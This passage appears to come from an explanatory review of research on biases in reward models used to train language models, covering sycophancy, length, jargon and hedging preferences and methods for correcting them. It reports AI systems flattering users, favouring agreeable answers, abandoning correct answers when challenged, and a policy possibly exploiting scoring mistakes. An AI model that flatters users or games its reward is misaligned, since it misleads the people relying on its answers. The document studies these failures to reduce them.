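The reward models chose answers with lists about as often as people did, and disagreed with people in only about one pair in eight. They also chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but here they disagreed with people in 40.6 percent of pairs (the miscalibration rate). These disagreements are noise rather than directional bias, because the nearly equal overall rates mean that they must split almost evenly. In about 20 pairs out of 100, the model preferred the sycophantic answer and people rejected it, and in about 20 others the reverse happened.

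Much of the noise may come from the human judges. All three agreed on only 22 percent of the pairs for sycophancy and 16 percent of those for length, while three judges choosing at random would all agree on 25 percent. With majorities this unstable, even a perfect model of human preferences would often differ from them.

The models and people disagreed about jargon mostly in one direction. The miscalibration rate was just over 50 percent, and the models chose jargon 26.6 points more often than people did. Those figures imply that the models chose the jargon and people didn't in about 38 pairs out of 100, while the reverse happened in about 12. But the models chose jargon 47.5 percent of the time, which is close to indifference, so they seem to have failed to learn that people dislike jargon more than they exaggerated any liking for it.

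Bharadwaj and colleagues also had three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge the pairs. The models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The questions asked for opinions, so the result shows that the models favored agreeable answers, but not necessarily false ones.

### Did the reward models amplify human bias?

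Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models turn slight patterns in their training data into strong preferences. They examined 2,500 of the training comparisons and found that when only one of the two answers was a list, the list was labelled as preferred 65.5 percent of the time. The trained models chose lists in 89.5 percent of the counterfactual pairs.

The apparent increase is large, but the two figures come from different kinds of pairs, as in Zhou and colleagues' test of hedging. A list in the training data may lose because it contains a mistake, while the counterfactual pairs differ in little besides the list. People shown the same counterfactual pairs chose the lists about as often as the models did, so the experiment shows no amplification for lists.

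The researchers also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with choices on the counterfactual pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, which they describe as nearly three times more predictive. But the signs are opposite, meaning that on average people slightly disfavored the features and the model favored them. If the model had exaggerated people's bias, its correlation should have been more negative than theirs, so the positive correlation shows a disagreement with people instead.

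The training labels were mostly not human, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call them human preferences. They come from a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward*:

| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People's ratings of helpfulness | 7,221 | 9% |
| People's labels for safety | 6,709 | 8% |

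For the safety labels, people marked whether a request was harmful and whether an answer refused it. A fixed rule then ranked refusals higher for harmful requests and compliance higher for harmless ones, so the labels don't record anyone's preference between two answers. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested used a later version of the collection. That version left out about 5,000 of the pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, but the proportions are similar.

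The 65.5 percent figure therefore mainly reflects ArmoRM's preference for lists. Liu and colleagues also noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. They suspected a bias in its ratings, so they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores before choosing which pairs to keep.

Length and vagueness are harder to explain, because the reward models favored both even though neither the training labels nor the new judges did. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that both features had much the same relation to the labels as to the judges' choices on the counterfactual pairs, and that the judges leaned against both.

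In ordinary datasets, people choose the longer answer more than half the time, but they chose it only a third of the time here, when GPT-4o had lengthened an answer without being asked to add information. This suggests that people usually want the information that comes with length, and that a reward model can learn to favour the length itself.

With about 90 usable pairs per feature, the human percentages have a margin of error of up to about ten points either way. That is small enough to confirm the gaps for length and jargon, but not to tell whether the models favored flattery slightly less than people did. The experiment did not train any chatbot against these reward models, so it can't show whether such training would widen the differences.

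### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen answer. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 new pairs.

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in conflict with people |
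|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were larger than the sampling error. Conflicts between the models and people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy, though both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

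The researchers plausibly explain them as overcorrection. The models had favored lists no more than people did, and flattery slightly less, so there was no excess to remove. But every new pair still trained them to penalize the feature. The new pairs also added the feature to an answer that had already lost a comparison, so a model could learn to associate lists with bad answers without learning when people want a list.

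Counterexamples can weaken a preference whatever its source, so successful retraining doesn't show where a bias came from. These preferences were easy to change, though. About a thousand well-chosen pairs affected the models' choices on jargon more than the tens of thousands of ordinary comparisons they had already learned from.

### The same judgments, different starting models

Some preferences survive much more training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built from Google's Gemma and others from Meta's Llama. Each model scored a large set of one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

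One developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons, building one from Gemma and the other from Llama. In earlier work with the same question, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest.

To measure this more generally, Christian and colleagues used a word list from psychology that separates agency, or individual goals (success, ability, freedom), from communion, or relationships (love, family, friendship). Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. When the researchers asked for the worst thing instead of the best, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency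 words for the Llama models.

The language models these reward models were built on differed in the same way. Gemma was more likely to answer with communion words and Llama with agency words, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions.

Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. The formula that reweights a model's answers by their reward also works backwards. If one model gives a word probability p and another gives it probability q, the logarithm of q/p shows how strongly a reward would have to favour that word to turn the first model into the second. The logarithm can be huge for words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers multiply it by the average of the two probabilities:

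score = ½(p + q) × ln(q / p)

If Gemma answers "Freedom" 1 percent of the time and Llama 40 percent, the score is the average of the two probabilities (0.205) times the natural logarithm of their ratio (3.69), or about 0.76. A nonsense word with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a larger logarithm, 6.9, but scores only 0.000003 because its average probability is so small. In the real comparison of the smallest Gemma with a small Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score out of more than 85,000 possible answers, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap tended to be wider between larger models.

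### How much preference data removes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma model had learned to score words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model had learned to score words such as "families" and "marriages" higher.

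The researchers varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, using a different collection of comparisons. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely close it. The choice of collection made little difference.

That amount was not enough for a third starting model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its reward model favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and the gap between it and the other two remained after 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team also differed strikingly, even though they had learned from more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve its values. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same two reward models as half of their sample, so those models had learned from other judgments besides the Skywork labels.

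Because the judgments were identical, raters cannot have caused the difference between the Gemma and Llama reward models. But the experiment doesn't show which model's preferences are closer to people's, since Christian and colleagues did not ask people the same questions. There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing is, so neither preference can be shown to be wrong. The study used one-word answers, and a chatbot's longer answers might differ less.

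Ordinary comparisons may be slow to remove this preference because few of them test it. A comparison between two answers to a programming question, for example, doesn't involve love or freedom. That would also explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining needed so few examples, since every new pair tested the relevant feature.

Two other studies point to the starting model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they started from, or by a closely related one, even after accounting for differences in training data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer toward it. They swapped the instruction-training examples between two language models, OLMo and T5, and trained every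 combination three times with different random settings.

Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models trained on the same examples did, which is evidence that the examples did not cause the errors. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping them by examples gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

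A score of 0.104 is still low, so pretraining explains only part of the variation. OLMo and T5 also differ in both design and pretraining data. The swapped data consisted of example answers for the models to imitate, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about raters who compare answers.

### Asking for the chance of success and of failure

Pretraining doesn't settle everything, because later training can move the same starting model a long way. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 language models 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, new businesses and exercise routines. They asked each model for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100 percent. The researchers call the deviation skew, which is unrelated to Bharadwaj and colleagues' skew rate:

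skew = chance of success − (100 − chance of failure)

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but some topics still feel unfamiliar. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimated a 72 percent chance of passing and a 20 percent chance of failing. The skew is 72 − (100 − 20), or −8, which counts as pessimistic. Across all 60 scenarios, the model's skew averaged +10.0.

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged −5.1 and −7.7. When a scenario stated the true probability, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared.

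The measure tests consistency, not accuracy, although Cho and Koshiyama describe the 14 as optimistic. A model that gave every venture a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of failure would have a skew of zero, no matter how many failed. So would a demand planner who always forecast too high, as long as the planner's two figures were consistent.

A positive skew can also come from overrating whatever the question mentions. The formula is the same as adding the two answers and subtracting 100, so an inflated chance of failure raises the score as much as an inflated chance of success. The researchers published separate averages for six of the models:

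| Model | Average chance of success | Average chance of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success. Claude Haiku and Gemini Pro put the average chance of success just below 50 percent, so their positive skew came only from their estimates of the chance of failure. The two GPT models and Gemini Flash put both outcomes above 50 percent. Cho and Koshiyama describe both patterns but still class all five models as optimistic. They also write that Sonnet underestimates opportunities, but the scenarios have no recorded outcomes to compare its estimates with.

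The direction of the bias also changed with the question. In a small trial with seven models and ten scenarios, all seven rated opportunities as more significant than risks, but six leaned toward caution when asked how strongly they would recommend going ahead.

### What later training did to the estimates

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 pretrained models with the chat versions their developers made from them. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, which are its adjustable values.

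| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
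| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

By this measure, later training moved all four Llama models toward optimism and all five Qwen models away from it. Since the models in each pair share their pretraining, something in the later training must have caused most of the change. The 14B Qwen model's skew fell almost to zero, but the 4B model's went from near zero to −15.5, so the Qwen models did not all become more consistent.

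The evidence is weaker than 11 pairs might suggest. Models in one family share much of their training recipe, so the five Qwen results are not independent. Some pretrained models also often failed to answer in the required format. Before later training, the two larger Llama models gave usable answers only about 60 percent of the time, and the Mistral model only 11 percent.

The study also can't trace the changes to raters, because only part of later training uses human judgments and the experiment compares the models only before and after all of it. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness, which may encourage high estimates, while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness. To test this, they would need to know how the companies' reward models scored high and low estimates. They also had no human results for comparison, so we don't know whether the raters' own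 estimates would have added up to more than 100.

### Which biases come from people

Of the preferences that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the one for lists seems the most likely to have come from people, since people and reward models chose lists equally often in the same pairs and the training labels also favored lists. But most of those labels came from ArmoRM, an earlier reward model. The preference may have passed from people to ArmoRM and then to the newer models, or the newer models may have acquired it in pretraining.

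A better test is to change the judgments and see whether the bias changes too. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by length, the reward model's preference for long answers almost disappeared on two datasets, so the judgments had largely caused it there. It hardly changed on the third. This fits the result for the Skywork models, which favored long answers although their labels did not. The preference for length therefore seems to have more than one source. The source of the Skywork models' preference for vague answers is unknown.

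The difference between "Love" and "Freedom" comes from the starting model, and the changes in probability estimates come from the later training recipe. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the bias against hedging more likely comes from the raters' judgments.

Studies disagree about which stage of training makes models sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* concludes that sycophancy is usually well established by the end of pretraining and instruction training, before raters compare any answers, so their preferences are probably not the main cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a longer history of conflicting results. One early study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but a later test of OpenAI's pretrained models did not reproduce the result. A comparison of 17 models found that later training increased sycophancy.

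Part of the disagreement may come from using "sycophancy" for two kinds of behaviour. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that separates going along with an opinion in the user's question from abandoning a correct answer when the user just challenges it. The second kind was largely absent from the pretrained models that the researchers could measure, but present after later training. Internet text might teach a model to go along with a user's opinion, but it doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model to abandon correct answers when challenged.

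Raters can still contribute to a bias that originates early. Shapira and colleagues show that even a slight preference among raters can strengthen a habit the model already has.

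## Methods for correcting a biased signal

A developer who suspects a directional bias can intervene while people judge the answers, while the reward model learns from those judgments, or after the reward model is finished. The developer can also replace the model's single score with a list of criteria. Correcting a finished reward model takes the least work because it requires neither new judgments nor new training.

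### Better judgments from raters

Instructions do not reliably remove a bias. Forecasters who knew of a high service target gave forecasts that were too high even when asked for the most likely sales, and crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers even when told to check facts. Neither experiment included a group without the instructions, so the instructions may have reduced the error without removing it.

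Choosing different raters may help a little, since experts favoured wordier answers slightly less than non-experts did. Hiring more independent raters does not remove a preference they all share. Using raters who did not write the prompts might reduce sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues did not test that conjecture.

A company can measure the remaining bias with reference items, which are questions whose right answers it already knows. Suppose it mixes in pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Raters pick the right answer 90 percent of the time when it is the longer of the two, and 70 percent of the time when it is the shorter. The log-odds of those choices are 2.20 and 0.85. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference for length adds to the preference for correctness when the right answer is longer and works against it when the right answer is shorter:

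correctness + length = 2.20
correctness − length = 0.85

The solution is 1.52 points for correctness and 0.67 for length. With 100 judgments of each kind, chance could move the length estimate by about 0.4 up or down, so the company would need many more judgments to measure a small bias or to measure each rater separately. The method also needs questions with checkable answers, which rules out most matters of tone and style.

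Raters can also correct what a model has inferred from their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw the model's explanation in words, for example that they love highly emotional films. Of these, some could only confirm or delete the statements, while others could change them on a five-level scale.

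The researchers then tested how well the model predicted choices it had not learned from. Confirming and deleting raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for moral dilemmas but did not help for films. The five-level scale raised it by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Participants preferred the edited profile of their tastes in every version, including the one where editing did not improve accuracy, so their approval is weak evidence that a correction worked.

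The experiments did not test whether editing removes a directional bias. They measured accuracy by predicting the same person's other choices, so predictions that reproduced a bias present in all those choices would have counted as correct. Editing could remove a preference for long answers only if raters rejected that preference when they saw it written down.

### Separate scores for length and quality

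Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the reward model so that it gives each answer two scores, Q for quality and L for length. During training, the sum Q + L has to predict which answer people chose, under the usual Bradley-Terry rule. An extra penalty separates the two scores:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

This penalty is lowest when Q has no correlation with length and L follows length exactly. Another term discourages the two scores from relying on the same internal features. After training, developers discard L and train the policy on Q alone.

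The researchers trained ODIN on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and annotated. A rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Accuracy still depended heavily on which answer people had chosen:

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
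| Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

People chose the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model favoured the longer answer in about 78 percent of pairs, and that ODIN still did so in about 73 percent. A score can be uncorrelated with length across a whole dataset and still favour the longer answer to each question, because some questions attract longer answers than others. Training compares answers to the same question, so a remaining preference for length matters within each question rather than across the dataset.

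ODIN still improved the trained chatbots. Eight students compared answers from chatbots trained with ODIN to answers from chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model, some of which were also trained with a length penalty. When answers were of similar length, the students preferred the ODIN chatbots in every comparison.

### Training on answers to other questions

Using ODIN requires knowing in advance that length is the problem. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried in *RRM* to remove the effects of many such features at once without listing them. They started from the fact that a reader can notice length, bold type or a stock opening without knowing the question.

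Suppose a training example asks how to boil an egg and has one chosen and one rejected answer. The method borrows the chosen and rejected answers from two other examples, perhaps about tax and Napoleon. The six answers form 15 pairs, which the method labels as responses to the egg question:

- In the original pair, the answer that people chose still wins.
- In eight pairs, only one answer is about eggs. That answer wins, even if people had rejected it in the original pair.
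- In six pairs, neither answer is about eggs, so the label is a tie.

If people chose the longer answer in 80 percent of the original examples, a reward model could predict 80 percent of their choices by counting words. In the eight new mixed pairs, chosen and rejected answers appear equally often on both sides, so across the dataset, the winner in these pairs is longer only half the time. Counting words would therefore give the right result in about 53 percent of the nine pairs with a winner ((0.8 + 8 × 0.5) / 9). In the six ties, training penalizes the reward model for preferring either answer.

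The method raised a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench test set from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. A chatbot trained with the new reward model won 52.5 percent of comparisons on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, up from 33.5 percent with the ordinary one.

Liu and colleagues argue that features such as length cannot influence the choices of a reward model trained on these pairs. But the data still includes the original pairs, and people chose the longer answer in 80 percent of them. A flexible model could learn to reward length only in answers that address the question, and it would still fit all the new labels. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that earlier methods typically lack a rigorous guarantee that they reduce bias.

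The method also cannot remove sycophancy, because nobody can tell whether an answer agrees with the user without reading what the user wrote.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that adds pairs to teach the reward model what quality is. Crome uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and to rewrite answers so they are better or worse in one of those respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Like RRM, Crome also pairs answers with unrelated questions and labels them as ties.

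With one Gemma model, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2 percent after ordinary training, 82.5 percent with RRM and 87.8 percent with Crome. Crome's largest gain over RRM was on safety questions, from 74.7 to 87.1 percent. These results are for a reward model that takes both answers as input together. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, Crome scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions, at 65.8 percent compared with 69.2 percent.

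### Subtracting the typical score for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they look at the scores of other answers of about the same length:

corrected lead of A over B = original lead − (typical score at A's length − typical score at B's length)

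Suppose answers of about 2,000 characters typically score 1.0 and answers of about 1,000 characters typically score 0.4. If a long answer scores 1.3 and a short one scores 0.9, the long answer leads by 0.4 points. The typical scores for those lengths differ by 0.6 points, so correcting for length puts the short answer ahead by 0.2.

The simplest version averages the scores of all answers within a fixed distance of the target length. A more robust version fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving more weight to the closest ones. It can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

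The researchers tested the method on 33 reward models, and it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.21, partly because reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be too weak for one and too strong for another. Applying a fixed penalty first and then the calibration gave the best results on RewardBench, raising accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. In the worst case, accuracy fell by about one point.

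Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train chatbots. These chatbots did better on length-controlled AlpacaEval than ones trained on the original scores, by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 and 7 points for Gemma 2. That benchmark also subtracts the effect of length, so it favours the same kind of correction.

The calibration is right only if long and short answers are equally good on average. Otherwise it removes part of the score that reflects real quality, as AlpacaEval's length correction can.

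### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers called activations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that represents length, hedging or another unwanted feature, and removed it before the model calculated the score.

To find the part that represents length, they gave the reward model verbose and concise versions of correct answers. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

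p = average for verbose answers − average for concise answers, rescaled to length 1

The result is a direction in the space of activations, called a difference-of-means probe. For an answer with activations h, the correction is

corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, which measures how far h extends in the direction p. The strength α is usually 1, which completely removes the component of h in that direction.

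Real reward models have thousands of activations, but two are enough for an example. If the average is (4, 6) for verbose answers and (1, 2) for concise ones, the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). Now take two answers that differ only in verbosity:

| | Concise answer | Verbose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (h) | (2, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Extent along p (p · h) | 2 | 7 |
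| Part to remove | (1.2, 1.6) | (4.2, 5.6) |
| Corrected activations | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |

If the score is the first number plus half the second, the verbose answer scores 7.5 and the other scores 2.5 before the correction, and both score 0.5 after it. Differences perpendicular to p would remain, so a model can still distinguish good answers from bad ones if it represents quality in a different direction.

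### When a preference for length reverses

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, an older one built on a model called DeBERTa and four newer ones. They used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and two versions of a correct one. The concise versions averaged 171 words and the wrong answers 184. The verbose versions repeated the same solution with more explanation and averaged 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one:

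| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model strongly favoured verbose answers. It could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7 percent accuracy came from length, and the correction reduced its accuracy to about chance. The newer models instead gave correct answers lower scores for being verbose. The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of them, but the improvement for Skywork Llama was too small to be statistically significant.

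Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and this seems to have taught the models to penalize even correct answers for being long. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same model with and without the curation.

Although the newer models penalized verbose mathematics, their scores on RewardBench 2, a broader test, still correlated positively with length, at between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. A correction that reduces the penalty can therefore strengthen a general preference for length. The correction raised the AllenAI model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

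### Hedging and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues applied the same method to hedging. They put either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the same answer. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The loss ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After the correction, hedging changed accuracy by less than four points in every model.

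After the correction, Skywork Llama's scores also partly reflected its own uncertainty, which the bias against hedging had hidden. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, the model had scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version almost every time, whether or not it could identify the right answer itself. The correction lowered this rate to 65 percent on questions it got right and 34 percent on questions it got wrong.

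Removing too much can destroy such information. In a related test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and measured whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength (α = 1). For Skywork Llama, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at full strength but stayed at 0.35 at half strength. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero for all five models. The right strength depends on the model, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

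The researchers also reduced some models' tendency to favour an answer because of its position in a list. Removing the length, position and hedging biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Their statistical test shows only that the loss was below five percentage points. Five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on that benchmark's leaderboard.

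### Choosing among answers to the same question

Fein and colleagues compared their method with Huang and colleagues' calibration on best-of-64 selection. On AlpacaEval questions, the calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. But as with ODIN, it did not remove the correlation among answers to the same question, which are the choices that matter in training. There, the strength was 0.10 without any correction, 0.12 with the calibration and 0.04 with Fein and colleagues' method.

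The corrections made little difference to accuracy on mathematics problems, where the selected answers were correct 62.1 percent of the time without a correction, 61.2 percent with the calibration and 62.8 percent after removing the direction for length. The direction may also need to come from questions similar to those it is used on. For AlpacaEval, the researchers built new probes from long and short answers to other AlpacaEval questions instead of reusing the mathematics probes.

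### Why sycophancy resisted the method

To test reward models for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it between 24 and 63 percent of the time on questions they had gotten right without a suggestion.

Removing the direction for agreement with the user often reduced this error, but it also made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions. On one set of reasoning tasks, Skywork Qwen 8B followed a wrong suggestion 36.5 percent of the time before the correction and 16.0 percent afterwards. A correct suggestion had helped on 57.0 percent of the questions it got wrong by itself, but helped on only 16.8 percent after the correction. For the AllenAI model on mathematics, the correction raised harmful agreement from 75.6 to 88.7 percent and lowered helpful agreement from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

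The direction represents agreement in general, so removing it penalizes agreement with users whether they are right or wrong. A simple classifier trained on the activations to separate harmful from helpful agreement scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore had no clear direction for sycophancy that the method could remove.

Retraining may work better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that learns separate representations for features that cause quality and features that do not. The paper reports that this made scores less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

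### Scoring answers by explicit criteria

A reward model's single score does not show why one answer scored higher than another. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) replaced that score with a weighted sum of separate criteria. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. Their experiments used the 89 most relevant criteria.

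A language model scored each answer on every criterion and ranked the answers as a whole, guided by the constitution. The researchers then fitted the weights that best predicted the rankings. They did this with three models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, so the original preferences came from AI rather than human raters.

One criterion measures sycophancy by comparing the model's answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The grader needs this comparison because a single answer cannot show whether the model agrees out of deference. If the new answers differ in substance, the grader gives the original answer a higher sycophancy score.

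The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, so the reward encouraged it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers could see the error in Gemma's weight and correct it by changing the number, whereas in an ordinary reward model the error would not have been directly visible.

In this invented example, accuracy has a weight of 1 and only the weight on sycophancy changes:

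| | Accuracy | Sycophancy | Reward at +0.4 | Reward at 0 | Reward at −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | 3 | 4 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Frank answer | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The flattering answer wins only when the weight on flattery is positive. Developers can prevent this by fixing the signs of the weights in advance, so that desirable behaviours never reduce the reward and undesirable ones never increase it. The rankings then determine only how much each criterion matters. However, the weight on flattery may still be zero, which removes the reward for flattery without penalizing it.

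To test a penalty, the researchers used the modified reward to choose the best of several answers to each prompt, then trained the models to imitate those answers. They asked the trained models to rate the same text on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. At the strongest penalties, the difference was smaller than in the existing models the researchers tested, but it did not disappear. Results with fixed signs were similar.

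Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether the criteria could block a bias that nobody had noticed. They deliberately changed some preferences between job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the trained models, which also showed it when recommending films. With the criteria-based reward, the recommendations changed little. One criterion penalizes treating men and women differently, but none records which gender an answer favours, so the reward had no direct way to learn the stereotype. It could still have learned it indirectly from other criteria that happened to correlate with stereotyped answers.

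The same control can add a bias. When the researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones, the trained models moved to the right, including on topics they had not trained on. Changing the weights could move a model across a range about as wide as the differences between existing models. Whoever sets the weights can therefore replace the raters' views with their own. The choices of constitution, the model that turns it into criteria and the model that does the scoring have similar effects. Explicit weights let outsiders see some of these choices, but only if the developer publishes them.

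The evidence comes from a mild form of training in which the models imitated the best answers from a fixed set. Reinforcement learning would let a model search for new answers that exploit scoring mistakes. Even in these experiments, a strong penalty sometimes favoured the more sycophantic answer because the grader had scored its sycophancy too low.

### What each method assumes

All of these methods require someone to decide what an unbiased judgment would look like:

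| Method | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| Reference items | Which answers are right |
| ODIN | That quality has no correlation with length |
| RRM | That features unrelated to the question are not part of quality |
| Crome | Which qualities matter, a decision left to a language model |
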